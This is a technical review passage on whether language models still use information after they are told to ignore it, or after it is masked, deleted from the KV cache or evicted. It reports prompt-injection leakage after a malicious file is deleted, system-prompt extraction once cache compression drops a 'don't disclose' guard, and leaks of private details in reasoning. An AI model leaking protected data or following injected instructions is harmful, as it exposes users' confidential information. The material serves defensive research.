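*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, Anthropic, 2026) gives the clearest sign that a concept can be present in a model without reaching its output. Claude models copied out a sentence while told to think, or not to think, about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The similarity between the model's vectors and a vector for "aquariums" was lower under "don't think", but often still above the level for unrelated words. It was still above that level at the final layer in Claude 3 models, but in Opus 4.1 it had fallen to that level by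 then, so it should have had almost no effect on the next token. However, the test measures only one direction in the vectors, so information about aquariums could have reached the output through another.

### Models trained to answer "forgot"

Training can make a model withhold information more reliably than an instruction can, without removing the information. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to respond to a pair of markers around something they should forget. With "Paris" between the markers, the model should answer "forgot" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. With "Japan" between them, it should answer the same question normally. The training loss adds two terms:

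loss = −log P("forgot" | matching item, question) − log P(correct answer | other item, question)

On held-out questions of the kind used in training, the smaller Llama 2 correctly said "forgot" 85% of the time and answered 80% of the questions it should still answer. On general-knowledge questions, it correctly said "forgot" 92.3% of the time but answered only 42.7% of the rest. With a plain instruction, the model scored 0 on both measures. The instruction presumably didn't erase the model's knowledge, so the zeros probably reflect answers in the wrong format.

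Takashiro and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the answer changed. This method applies the model's final output step to the vectors of earlier layers to show which word would rank highest at each layer. At the last position of the prompt, "forgot" became the top word only in the final layer. "Paris" appeared at a slightly earlier position, whether or not the model was supposed to forget it. The researchers conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

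The conclusion is probably right, but the study's summary measure is weak evidence for it. The measure counts the layers in which the lens ranks the true answer first. With the main training method, it averaged between 0.02 and 0.35 for models with 32 layers, so the answer was usually not the top word in any layer. When the researchers trained only the last layer, all the earlier layers stayed identical to the original model's and must have kept whatever knowledge they had. The average was still close to zero, which the researchers interpret as more aggressive forgetting, but the lens was failing to show knowledge that remained in those layers.

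The task itself is better evidence that a model uses information even when it withholds it. To decide whether to say "forgot", the model has to work out that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is between the markers. Someone who knows that Paris is between the markers can then infer from "forgot" that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. An office assistant that refuses to discuss spring dates but rules out summer ones would leak the note's content in the same way.

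These experiments concern facts learned in training, so they don't show how a model would handle a fact that appears only in a marked passage of its prompt.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether models use the information present in them, on a task where the right computation is known exactly. They trained small two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions that encoded depth from the residual stream barely affected accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4 points.

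Removal is also an imperfect test, because a fact can contribute to a computation even if the model still works without it. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues on queries and keys suggested that the same information helps determine where the second layer attends.

Decoding methods can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment in which vectors steered a model's output in 5 of 72 cases where three decoding methods had all failed to read the answer from them.

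A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the information it had. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions a model had answered wrongly, a probe on the final layer picked the right answer 74% of the time. The paper describes this information as present but not used. However, the right answer might have been the model's close second choice, in which case the information did raise its probability. Testing this would require comparing the logits with and without the information.

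When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the text can show that withheld information is present, without a probe. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) tested models that were told to use placeholders such as "<address>" in place of private details while reasoning. They still wrote out at least one real detail between 19% and 78% of the time, depending on the model. In tests on confidential records, *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found that 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected information in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference.

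### Ignoring information compared with never having it

The most direct way to test whether a model uses information it was told to ignore is to compare its answers with those it gives when it never saw the information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) made this comparison for 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus one that mentioned neither. The table shows how far the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" moved, on average, from its value in the version without race and gender.

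| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted copy added to the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those of a model that really lacked the information. Even a shift of 1.34 in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by about 3.8.

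Some of this movement comes from the text of the instructions themselves, which can change an answer whatever the person's race or gender. Telling Qwen to ignore race and gender, for example, made it say "yes" more readily overall. The instructions did partly help if the aim is only for people of different groups to get the same answer. With the redacted copy, Christian and Mazor found no significant differences by race or gender, although the answers were still far from the blind ones. So the last row is better evidence that the instruction itself changed the decision than that the model was still using the person's race.

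If the office assistant is told to ignore the salary note, the note might still influence its answer about the migration, and so might the instruction itself. To separate these effects, a tester would keep the instruction fixed and replace the note with other text of the same length.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports a related failure with knowledge from training. Models told to forecast events using only what they knew before a given date behaved differently than they did on questions whose outcomes they really didn't know.

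Christian and Mazor gave a model the answer from a separate copy whose prompt omitted the person's race and gender, so the copy's answer couldn't depend on them. The model's own decisions then came much closer to those made without these details. But the models were unreliable when they had to decide for themselves whether to consult a copy and what to leave out. Told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy only 24% of the time and Qwen 30%, and 78% of Qwen's requests still contained gendered pronouns.

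## Whether information stays where the barrier is placed

A copy of a model that never sees a detail can't use it. But applications often have to remove a detail after the model has read it. For example, someone may notice halfway through a conversation that the salary note should not have been in the prompt. By then, the representations of later tokens may already contain information from the note, and blocking access to the note doesn't remove that information.

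### A route through a third token

Token A is "spring" in the note, token B is "migration" in the question, and token C is the last position, where the model produces its answer. In layer 1, B attends to A with a weight of 0.2. In layer 2, C attends to B with a weight of 0.5 and to A directly with a weight of 0.05. If each head copies information unchanged, C receives 0.05 of A directly and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 through B. The table shows how much of A would still reach C under different masks, ignoring the small rise in the other weights when a mask removes A.

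| Mask | A reaches C directly | A reaches C through B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| C can't read A in any layer | 0 | 0.10 |
| Neither B nor C can read A from layer 2 on | 0 | 0.10 |
| Neither B nor C can read A in any layer | 0 | 0 |

The mask in the third row covers every position but starts one layer too late. Only the last mask meets the conditions of the noninterference proof.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) tested how a noun's number reaches the verb, directly or through other words, when a model has to match a verb to a singular or plural noun. Blocking the verb position's attention to the noun, even across many layers, lowered performance by only about 10%. Blocking every token's attention to the noun had a significant effect, so other words were passing the noun's number along.

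### When later layers no longer need the source

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used attention knockout to find when information moves. This method blocks the last position from attending to chosen tokens, such as the person's name in a prompt about their birthplace, across a few neighboring layers. It then measures how much the probability of the predicted answer changes. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, information about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers wherever the subject appeared in the sentence.

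Later studies found similar windows. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the test across languages and found that blocking the subject or the relation did most of its damage in layers 10 to 20, for English and non-English prompts alike. But the layers aren't the same in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) disabled whole attention and feed-forward modules instead, and found that Qwen models rely unusually heavily on early attention at the subject's last token, so a barrier may have to start at an earlier layer in some models than in others.

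These studies concern facts that a model learned in training, and the prompt supplies only the subject. A knockout can also do damage for other reasons. The 2023 study found that blocking a prompt's first token usually lowered the answer's probability substantially, whatever that token was.

*Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) examines models that translate a sentence after seeing worked examples in the prompt. When the researchers hid only the examples, starting at some middle layer, the models translated as well as they did with nothing hidden. Hiding the source sentence too preserved quality only if it began at a much later layer, and in two model families it always reduced quality. By the middle layers, other positions evidently held whatever the models needed from the examples.

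A mask that starts late can have no effect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* examined a 32-layer model that changes language when a trigger phrase appears in its prompt. Blocking access to the phrase from the first layer onward removed the trigger's effect, but blocking it only in late layers changed nothing.

Information can also travel through a long chain of positions. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a small 12-layer model on chained sums such as "a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d". When each token could read only the current step, the model could no longer solve five-step problems. Accuracy recovered rapidly once tokens could also read the result of the previous step. Each step then passed on a result that depended on the first number, so that number could affect the final answer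 even though the last position never read it. The model did this only when the steps always came in order, so ordinary prose may produce less regular chains.

### Conclusions stored on later tokens

The information that moves may be a conclusion the model has drawn from the source rather than a copy of the source's words. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models a customer-service prompt with a field for the user's role, followed by a rule that an administrator could get a refund but a suspended user's request had to be referred to another team. After the model had processed the prompt, Li replaced only the field's cached keys and values with those for the other role. The model usually still acted on the original role.

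Li scores each edit from 0, where the model still follows the old role, to 1, where it behaves as if it had read the new role from the start. Recomputing everything after the field scored 1. Changing the field alone scored −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.005 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.137 in Mistral-7B. It scored 0.55 in a test with Llama-3.1-70B where the field was part of a stored user profile. The field's own entries also matter more when a question asks for nearly the exact text of the field. The paper's conclusion that these entries drive less than 1% of the decision is therefore too general.

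In another experiment, Li separated the conclusion from the field's content by keeping the role the same and changing one token in the rule, which reversed the correct action. Copying the cached entries of the tokens after the changed one into the original run reversed the model's decision almost completely, with scores between 0.998 and 1.009. Copying the changed token's own entries had almost no effect. Since the role was identical in both runs, the later tokens must have held the result of applying the rule to the role.

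In two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, the eight most influential later positions carried 74% to 79% of the effect, while eight random ones carried at most 3.5%. In the prompt Li describes, the influential positions included punctuation at the ends of rules. The information was less concentrated in Gemma and Mistral, where eight random positions scored 0.48.

In the office, suppose the salary note comes before a policy that the director must approve any salary above $140,000. The entries for the full stop at the end of the policy could then encode that the salary needs approval. Deleting the note's entries would remove the figure $142,000 but leave this conclusion, which depends on it.

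Models responded much more to Li's edits when they reasoned in writing. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, changing the field alone was enough to change its decision, because it read the field again. Reasoning would probably help less after a deletion, which leaves no new value to read.

### Deleting a document from the cache

Deleting a document from a conversation raises the same problem for every token after it. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, tested deletion with prompts in which two sentences gave different numbers for the same key. They deleted one sentence from the cache, moved the remaining entries to their new positions and asked the model for the key's number. The table gives the share of 96 prompts that each model answered correctly.

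| Model | Deletion only | Also recomputing 2% of later tokens | Recomputing all later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 89.6% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 13.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 90.6% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 11.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

The low scores in the first column can come from failed recall of the remaining number, not only from models giving the deleted one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test in *KVEraser* and inspected the errors. After a simple deletion, Qwen3-8B often gave the remaining number along with others that matched neither sentence. The state of the cache after the deletion interfered with legitimate recall more than it leaked the deleted number.

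Other tests in the KVEraser study show clearer leakage. In one, the deleted text was a malicious file with instructions to choose the wrong tool, and Qwen3-8B still chose the attacker's tool in 53 of 100 cases after the deletion. In another, the deleted text was a misleading passage, and about 20% of the model's answers to 822 questions still relied on it. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only cases where the text had misled the model before it was deleted.

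Yu and colleagues also deleted passages that they had not selected for being misleading. With deletion alone, Qwen3-30B answered 41.7% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 43.3% when it processed the edited prompt from scratch. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 54.7% and 57.0%. Yu and colleagues warn against concluding from accuracy alone that deletion is nearly enough, because the entries they don't recompute may still contain the deleted information. Even the entries they do recompute can depend on older ones that still hold it.

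KVEraser has a similar limitation. It replaces the deleted document's entries with learned ones that counteract its influence on later tokens, but leaves the later tokens' entries unchanged. With Llama-3.1-8B, KVEraser reached perfect accuracy on the two-number test and 90% to 94% on three sets of questions. In the malicious-file test, Qwen3-8B still chose the attacker's tool in 14 of 100 cases.

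### How much a later position retains

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, measured what information remains when a model loses access to text it has read. They trained models to reason in blocks, write a short summary of each block, and then delete the block from the cache. The model writes each summary while it can still attend to the block, so the summary's keys and values can hold information from the block that the summary's words leave out.

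To test this, they inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block and trained probes to read its digits from the cached entries of different summaries. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

| Summary the probe read | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Written before the passcode appeared | about 10% | about 10% |
| Written with the passcode visible | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Written after the passcode's block was gone | 26.7% | 23.0% |

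The summary in the last row never had access to the passcode, so any information it holds about the passcode must have come through the previous summary's entries. If the probe's 26.7% accuracy applied equally to each digit and its errors were independent, it would identify the whole passcode about once in 740 tries, compared with once in 100,000 for guessing. In a small model trained on artificial data, a trace of the deleted information was still present up to seven summaries later.

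A random passcode doesn't help solve a math problem, so Kontonis and colleagues tested separately whether models use the information that entries retain. They kept the words of each summary but recomputed its entries without access to the block. Accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The original entries probably supplied useful information, though some of the drop may have occurred because the model had never trained with recomputed entries.

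### Deletion that is exact

The standard exact remedy is to remove the document from the text and recompute every token after it. This takes longer the earlier the document appears. It also leaves in place anything the assistant wrote after reading the document, unless the system deletes that too.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Memory as a Cache*, avoid the recomputation by changing the architecture. Their model divides the context into blocks and encodes each one without reading the others. When it processes a new block, it reads the stored blocks but never changes them. Deleting one block therefore leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded it. In all 40 conditions of a test with a fact planted in one block, deleting that block reduced retrieval of the fact to the rate for prompts that never contained it.

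The block design requires training a model from scratch, so a company can't add it to an existing one. In models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, its perplexity ranged from 4.7% better to 2.8% worse than a comparable transformer's. But a transformer with rotary position encoding, which most current open models use, beat the block design by 7.4% to 8.5%. These results don't show whether the design would work as well in a much larger model.

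### Recurrent layers

In hybrid models, an attention mask doesn't stop the running state in the recurrent layers, which changes with each token roughly as

state(t) = a · state(t − 1) + b · input(t)

where *a* determines how much of the old state survives. If *a* is 0.99, 37% of what the salary note added to the state remains 100 tokens later, even if no later token can attend to the note.

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applied the knockout method to two versions of Mamba, an architecture built from recurrent layers. In the later middle layers, blocking information from the subject to the last position noticeably hurt performance, as it does in transformers. Recurrent layers can therefore carry specific content across a prompt, rather than only its general topic.

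The structural remedy for this route is for the software to save the state of every recurrent layer just before the note and restore it immediately afterwards. If the attention mask is also complete, no information from the note reaches later tokens. Removing the note later is harder because the state mixes all earlier tokens together and has no separate entry to delete. Li points out that for the hybrid model Falcon-H1, the software has to run the recurrent layers over the text again.

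### The gap that a removed passage leaves

A mask hides a passage's words but normally leaves a gap in the position numbers. If the note occupied positions 200 to 239, the question might still begin at 240, and the model could respond to that 40-position gap. Wang and Liu's design leaves a similar gap because later blocks keep their original position numbers.

Renumbering the later entries closes the gap but doesn't remove the information they took from the note. Recomputing the edited text does both. If the software has to keep the gap, it can pad passages to standard lengths, as Russinovich suggests. In Wang and Liu's model, closing the gap means re-encoding each later block at its new position, which is exact because no block depends on another.

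### Copies in permitted text

Masking or deleting a passage doesn't remove a fact that also appears somewhere else, such as in an old email that mentions Keller's salary. A label can follow a copy if the software made the copy, for example by quoting the note in a reply. For text that people wrote independently, someone has to judge what it reveals. This is hardest when no single passage contains the secret. If a permitted budget gives the total pay of a four-person team as $512,000 and another document shows that the other three earn $370,000 together, subtraction gives Keller's salary. No rule about positions or sources can find every such combination, because the secret follows from the meaning of the permitted documents taken together.

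## What containment costs in legitimate recall

A gate that filters by meaning might detect that the team budget reveals Keller's salary. It would also block some harmless documents, and more of them at a more cautious setting. This trade-off can be shown with an ROC curve, which plots the share of protected information that gets through against the share of permitted information that the model can still use, across settings. A perfect barrier lets through 0% of the protected information and keeps 100% of the permitted information. A barrier that blocks text at random blocks both kinds at the same rate, so its curve is a straight diagonal.

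### A gate that scores passages

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a classifier scores every passage for how confidential it looks. The scores of permitted passages follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of protected passages have the same spread and a mean of 2. The gate blocks everything above a threshold *t*, so

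permitted text kept = Φ(t)

protected text let through = Φ(t − 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

To keep 95% of the permitted text, the operator has to set *t* to 1.645, which lets through about 36% of the protected text. Cutting the leak to 1% requires lowering *t* to −0.326, which keeps only about 37% of the permitted text.

The table shows what happens as the two kinds of text grow more alike. The left column is the distance between their mean scores, in standard deviations.

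| Distance between the means | Protected text let through when the gate keeps 95% of permitted text | Permitted text kept when the gate lets through 1% of protected text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 95% |
| 3 | 9% | 75% |
| 2 | 36% | 37% |
| 1 | 74% | 9% |
| 0 | 95% | 1% |

The salary figure might put the note well above the memo on such a scale. But a confidential email saying only that the migration had moved to spring would look almost the same as the memo, so no threshold would separate them well.

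A distance of 2 means a random protected passage scores higher than a random permitted one 92% of the time. For comparison, *The Model's Tell* (2026) presents a detector that uses a model's token probabilities to recognize attempts to extract the model's context. On the same measure, the detector's main design scored at least 94% in every test across eleven models. If the detector's scores were normal with equal spreads, 94% would correspond to a distance of about 2.2. The comparison is loose because the detector scores requests rather than passages.

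### What an exact boundary cuts off

A gate based on where text came from, such as the hard mask Gupta applies before the softmax, doesn't score the text, so it has no threshold to adjust. If the labels are right, it blocks the whole protected span and leaves all the permitted text readable, even when the two are identical. Russinovich confirmed that an exact mask changes nothing in a prompt with no marked text, so legitimate recall is unaffected there.

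Containment can impair legitimate recall when permitted text depends on information across the boundary. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives an example of notes about a user called Troy. One note says that "she" began weekly therapy sessions, and only earlier notes make clear that "she" is Troy's girlfriend. A system that stores the notes in separate partitions can lose track of who "she" is.

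In the office, a permitted email might follow the salary note and read, "That date suits Brandt too." With the note masked, the assistant would probably take "that date" to mean March. The mask would keep "spring" out of the answer, but the assistant would be wrong about what Brandt agreed to. A better mask can't fix this, because the email's meaning depends on the text the company wants to hide.

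### Documents encoded separately

A stricter arrangement encodes each document separately, as in Wang and Liu's block design, and lets only the question and answer tokens attend to all of them. The application can then select which documents to include for each question.

Most research on this arrangement aims to save computation by reusing a document's cache in many prompts. It measures how much the boundaries reduce recall, but not leakage, because it hides nothing from the question. *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (Ma, Wang and Lan, 2024) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four sets of questions. The full-attention model in the table was trained on the same data as the fine-tuned one.

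| Questions | Full attention | Separate encoding, before fine-tuning | Separate encoding, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 73.2% | 42.9% | 72.2% |
| HotpotQA | 74.8% | 42.1% | 72.3% |
| Natural Questions | 61.5% | 48.3% | 60.4% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 66.5% | 75.1% |

The first two sets, which require the model to join facts from several documents, lost 30 and 33 percentage points before fine-tuning, compared with 13 and 9 for the other two. About 800 training steps recovered nearly all of these losses. The largest remaining gap was 2.5 points on HotpotQA, perhaps partly because the fine-tuning data included questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA but none from HotpotQA.

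In later tests, the recovery was less dependable. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) compared methods on five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. On its scale, 0 is a model's score without documents and 1 is its score when it processes the whole prompt normally.

| Method | Scientific papers | Other single documents | Questions joining several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoding with corrected positions | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
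| Block-Attention fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| KV Packet | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| CacheBlend | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

Scores fell even on single documents, because the test cut them into 512-token pieces and encoded each piece alone. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With only the positions corrected, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.41 on questions that require combining several documents, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.03.

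Fine-tuning with the Block-Attention recipe also made four of the five models worse at answering with ordinary full attention. The disagreement with Ma and colleagues may come partly from scoring, because Ma and colleagues accepted any reply of up to 200 tokens that contained a correct answer, whereas Shi and colleagues measured word overlap with a short reference answer. A model that learned to write longer replies would lose points only on word overlap.

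A better training method seems to close most of the gap. In *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with separate encoding to match the predictions of a frozen copy with full attention. On questions that join several parts of a long conversation, their four models averaged 42.3 with full attention, 27.9 with separate encoding before this training, and 40.6 after it. On another set of multi-document questions, the trained models did slightly better than the originals.

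Li and colleagues also found that the earlier Block-Attention model was poor at identifying which numbered paragraph matched a summary. It scored 12.2 on this task, compared with 65.7 for the full-attention model it started from. Each paragraph's number was at the beginning of its block, where attention behaves abnormally. Document titles are usually there too, so an assistant with this weakness might recall "March" but not which document it came from.

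### Why separate encoding hurts recall

Boundaries could reduce recall because tokens in one document can no longer attend to those in another, or because the model isn't used to the breaks between documents. *KV Packet* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes on 2,000 HotpotQA questions. Models tend to put spare attention on the first token of a text. When documents are encoded separately, each has its own first token, which draws attention away from the content.

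KV Packet places a few trained vectors before and after each document to absorb this attention, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the score from 0.215 to 0.423, compared with 0.460 for normal processing. Letting the documents attend to one another again, with the trained vectors still in place, added only 0.02. Most of the loss therefore came from the breaks. This makes sense for questions like these, because the model can still attend to every document and combine the facts while processing the question.

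The result may not hold for harder questions. On MuSiQue, which also requires joining facts, a smaller Llama model with KV Packet kept 57% of its normal score when it encoded 20 documents separately and 88% when it encoded them in groups of up to four. Grouping removes most of the breaks and lets some documents attend to others, so the test doesn't show which of the two helped.

Two other studies suggest that combining sources is the difficult part. In tests with images and document pages, *Kamera* (2026) found that accuracy dropped only when the answer had to connect information across separately encoded pieces. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) supplied only the documents relevant to each question, and multi-document accuracy was still lower than with normal processing, so irrelevant documents don't fully explain the loss.

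A company could preserve more legitimate recall by encoding all documents with the same label together and placing boundaries only where the label changes. Its choice of repair method also matters, because CacheBlend recomputes about 15% of the document tokens while they can attend to earlier documents, so information from the salary note could enter the memo's cache entries. KV Packet avoids this leak because it uses the same vectors for every document. It also did better than CacheBlend on questions that require combining several documents.

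### When compression deletes the guard

Serving software often saves memory by deleting cached keys and values that the model seems unlikely to need, a practice called eviction. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* that eviction can disable an instruction that serves as a barrier. They tested five eviction methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

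Each system prompt had two parts, a guard that told the model not to disclose its instructions and a directive that told it how to write its replies. Chen and colleagues compressed only the system prompt. They then either made an ordinary request to see whether the model followed the directive, or asked it to repeat its instructions to see how much of the directive it revealed.

With the guard first, the models generally kept following the directive even under heavy compression, but they soon began to reveal it because compression deleted a larger share of the guard than of the directive. Suppose the guard has 100 tokens, the directive that follows has 300, and the software keeps 200 of the 400. A method that keeps the most recent tokens would retain 200 from the directive and none from the guard. StreamingLLM, one of the tested methods, works this way except that it also keeps the first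 few tokens.

Leakage fell again at very high compression, because the models had lost too much of the directive to repeat it. This would look like an improvement in a test that measured only leakage.

Putting the directive first made directive following fail sooner, though the pattern didn't simply reverse. Chen and colleagues also tried two changes that left the total amount of deletion the same. One never deleted the guard's key words, which told the model not to disclose anything and gave it a refusal to use. The other deleted the same share of each part, which in the example would keep 50 tokens of the guard and 150 of the directive. Both changes reduced leakage with little harm to directive following. The researchers summarized the effect as

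score = ½ (gain in directive accuracy) + ½ (fall in leakage)

averaged over compression from 40% to 70%. StreamingLLM gained between 0.17 and 0.22, depending on the model and the change. The other four methods gained at most 0.05 on Llama and 0.12 on Qwen, and some of the smallest gains were within the margin of error. The score also combines the two sides, so a gain of 0.2 could mean that leakage fell by 0.4 and accuracy stayed the same.

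The K-Norm method already deleted similar shares of both parts, but it still leaked because it often deleted the wrong tokens. An instruction not to use the salary note could fail in the same way, since it works only while enough of it stays in the cache. The software applies a hard mask from outside the text, so the mask doesn't depend on an instruction staying in the cache.

### Benchmarks that score both sides

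Several recent benchmarks test how a model handles permitted and protected information together. The CIMemories benchmark, as *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes it, provides a model with profiles that each contain over 100 personal details, and labels every detail as necessary or inappropriate for a given task. For a loan application, the person's income is necessary and their medical history is inappropriate. A rule that always hides certain details can't do well, because the right choice depends on the task.

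*HEAMS* (2026) tests systems that store information about users. It counts how many disallowed details a reply reveals and how many allowed ones it includes, so a system can't score well by withholding everything. It also reports both figures for helpful replies alone, which prevents refusals from counting as good protection.

*PiSAs* (2026) does something similar for agents that serve several users and share a memory. It measures completeness when the agents gather information, since they can't later use what they didn't gather. It also compares mild privacy instructions with strict ones, such as "If in doubt, leave it out." A strict instruction resembles a lower threshold on the classifier, and one would expect it to reduce both leaks and permitted information.

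Small leaks also add up. *It Takes Two* (2026) measured the share of personal details that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters revealed inappropriately on CIMemories. After 48 tasks, the original model had revealed about 26%, while a version trained to distinguish appropriate from inappropriate disclosure had revealed less than 5%. The leak rate for a single answer can therefore understate how much a barrier leaks over months of use.

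All of these benchmarks score only what appears in the output, so they don't test for noninterference.

### An experiment that would measure the trade-off

The studies cited here leave several combinations untested. Shi and colleagues measured recall with separate encoding and with eviction, but left privacy to future work. Chen and colleagues measured leakage with eviction, but they paired it with a measure of instruction following rather than factual recall. The main studies of entrainment heads tested recall of facts from training, not recall of permitted text that appears beside protected text.

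Russinovich came closest to a complete test. Six models trained to ignore marked text never retrieved a fact placed inside it, the same result as with an exact mask, and they retrieved facts placed elsewhere at least 99% of the time. But each fact appeared in only one place, so the models never had to distinguish a permitted passage from a protected paraphrase of it.

A decisive experiment would use several hundred prompts like the office one, each with a permitted passage, a protected passage and a question that the permitted passage answers. The protected passages would range from unrelated text to a close paraphrase of the permitted one with a different date. Some questions would require two permitted documents, and some permitted passages would refer back to the protected one. The same model would answer every prompt under each of these conditions: no barrier, an instruction, selected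 heads switched off, finite penalties of several strengths, separate encoding and an exact mask.

To measure influence, the researchers would replace the protected passage with other text of the same length and compare the model's output probabilities. The difference must be zero under the exact mask, so any other result would mean the software has a bug.

To measure leaks that a reader could notice, a second model would judge whether each answer used the protected passage. Such judges make mistakes. Russinovich's judge, GPT-4.1, wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of answers, and a model with 4 billion parameters wrongly flagged 65%. The exact mask gives the rate of false alarms for each set of prompts, so the two quantities could be

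leakage = (flagged with barrier − flagged with mask) / (flagged without barrier − flagged with mask)

recall = (score with barrier − score without documents) / (best score − score without documents)

The best score is what the model gets with no barrier when neutral text replaces the protected passage. Suppose the judge flags 3% of answers with the mask, 60% without a barrier and 12% with an instruction. The instruction's leakage is (12 − 3)/(60 − 3), or about 16%. If the model scores 20 without documents, 90 at best and 76 with the instruction, recall with the instruction is (76 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 80%. These two percentages give the instruction one point on the trade-off plot, and a penalty tested at several strengths would give a curve.

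The experiment would need at least 300 prompts for each level of similarity, because even zero leaks in 300 independent trials are consistent with a true rate of about 1%. Researchers should also measure the exact mask's recall instead of assuming it is perfect. Recall would probably be poor on passages that refer back to hidden text. On close paraphrases, recall might be better with the mask than with no barrier, because "spring" would no longer compete with "March" for attention.
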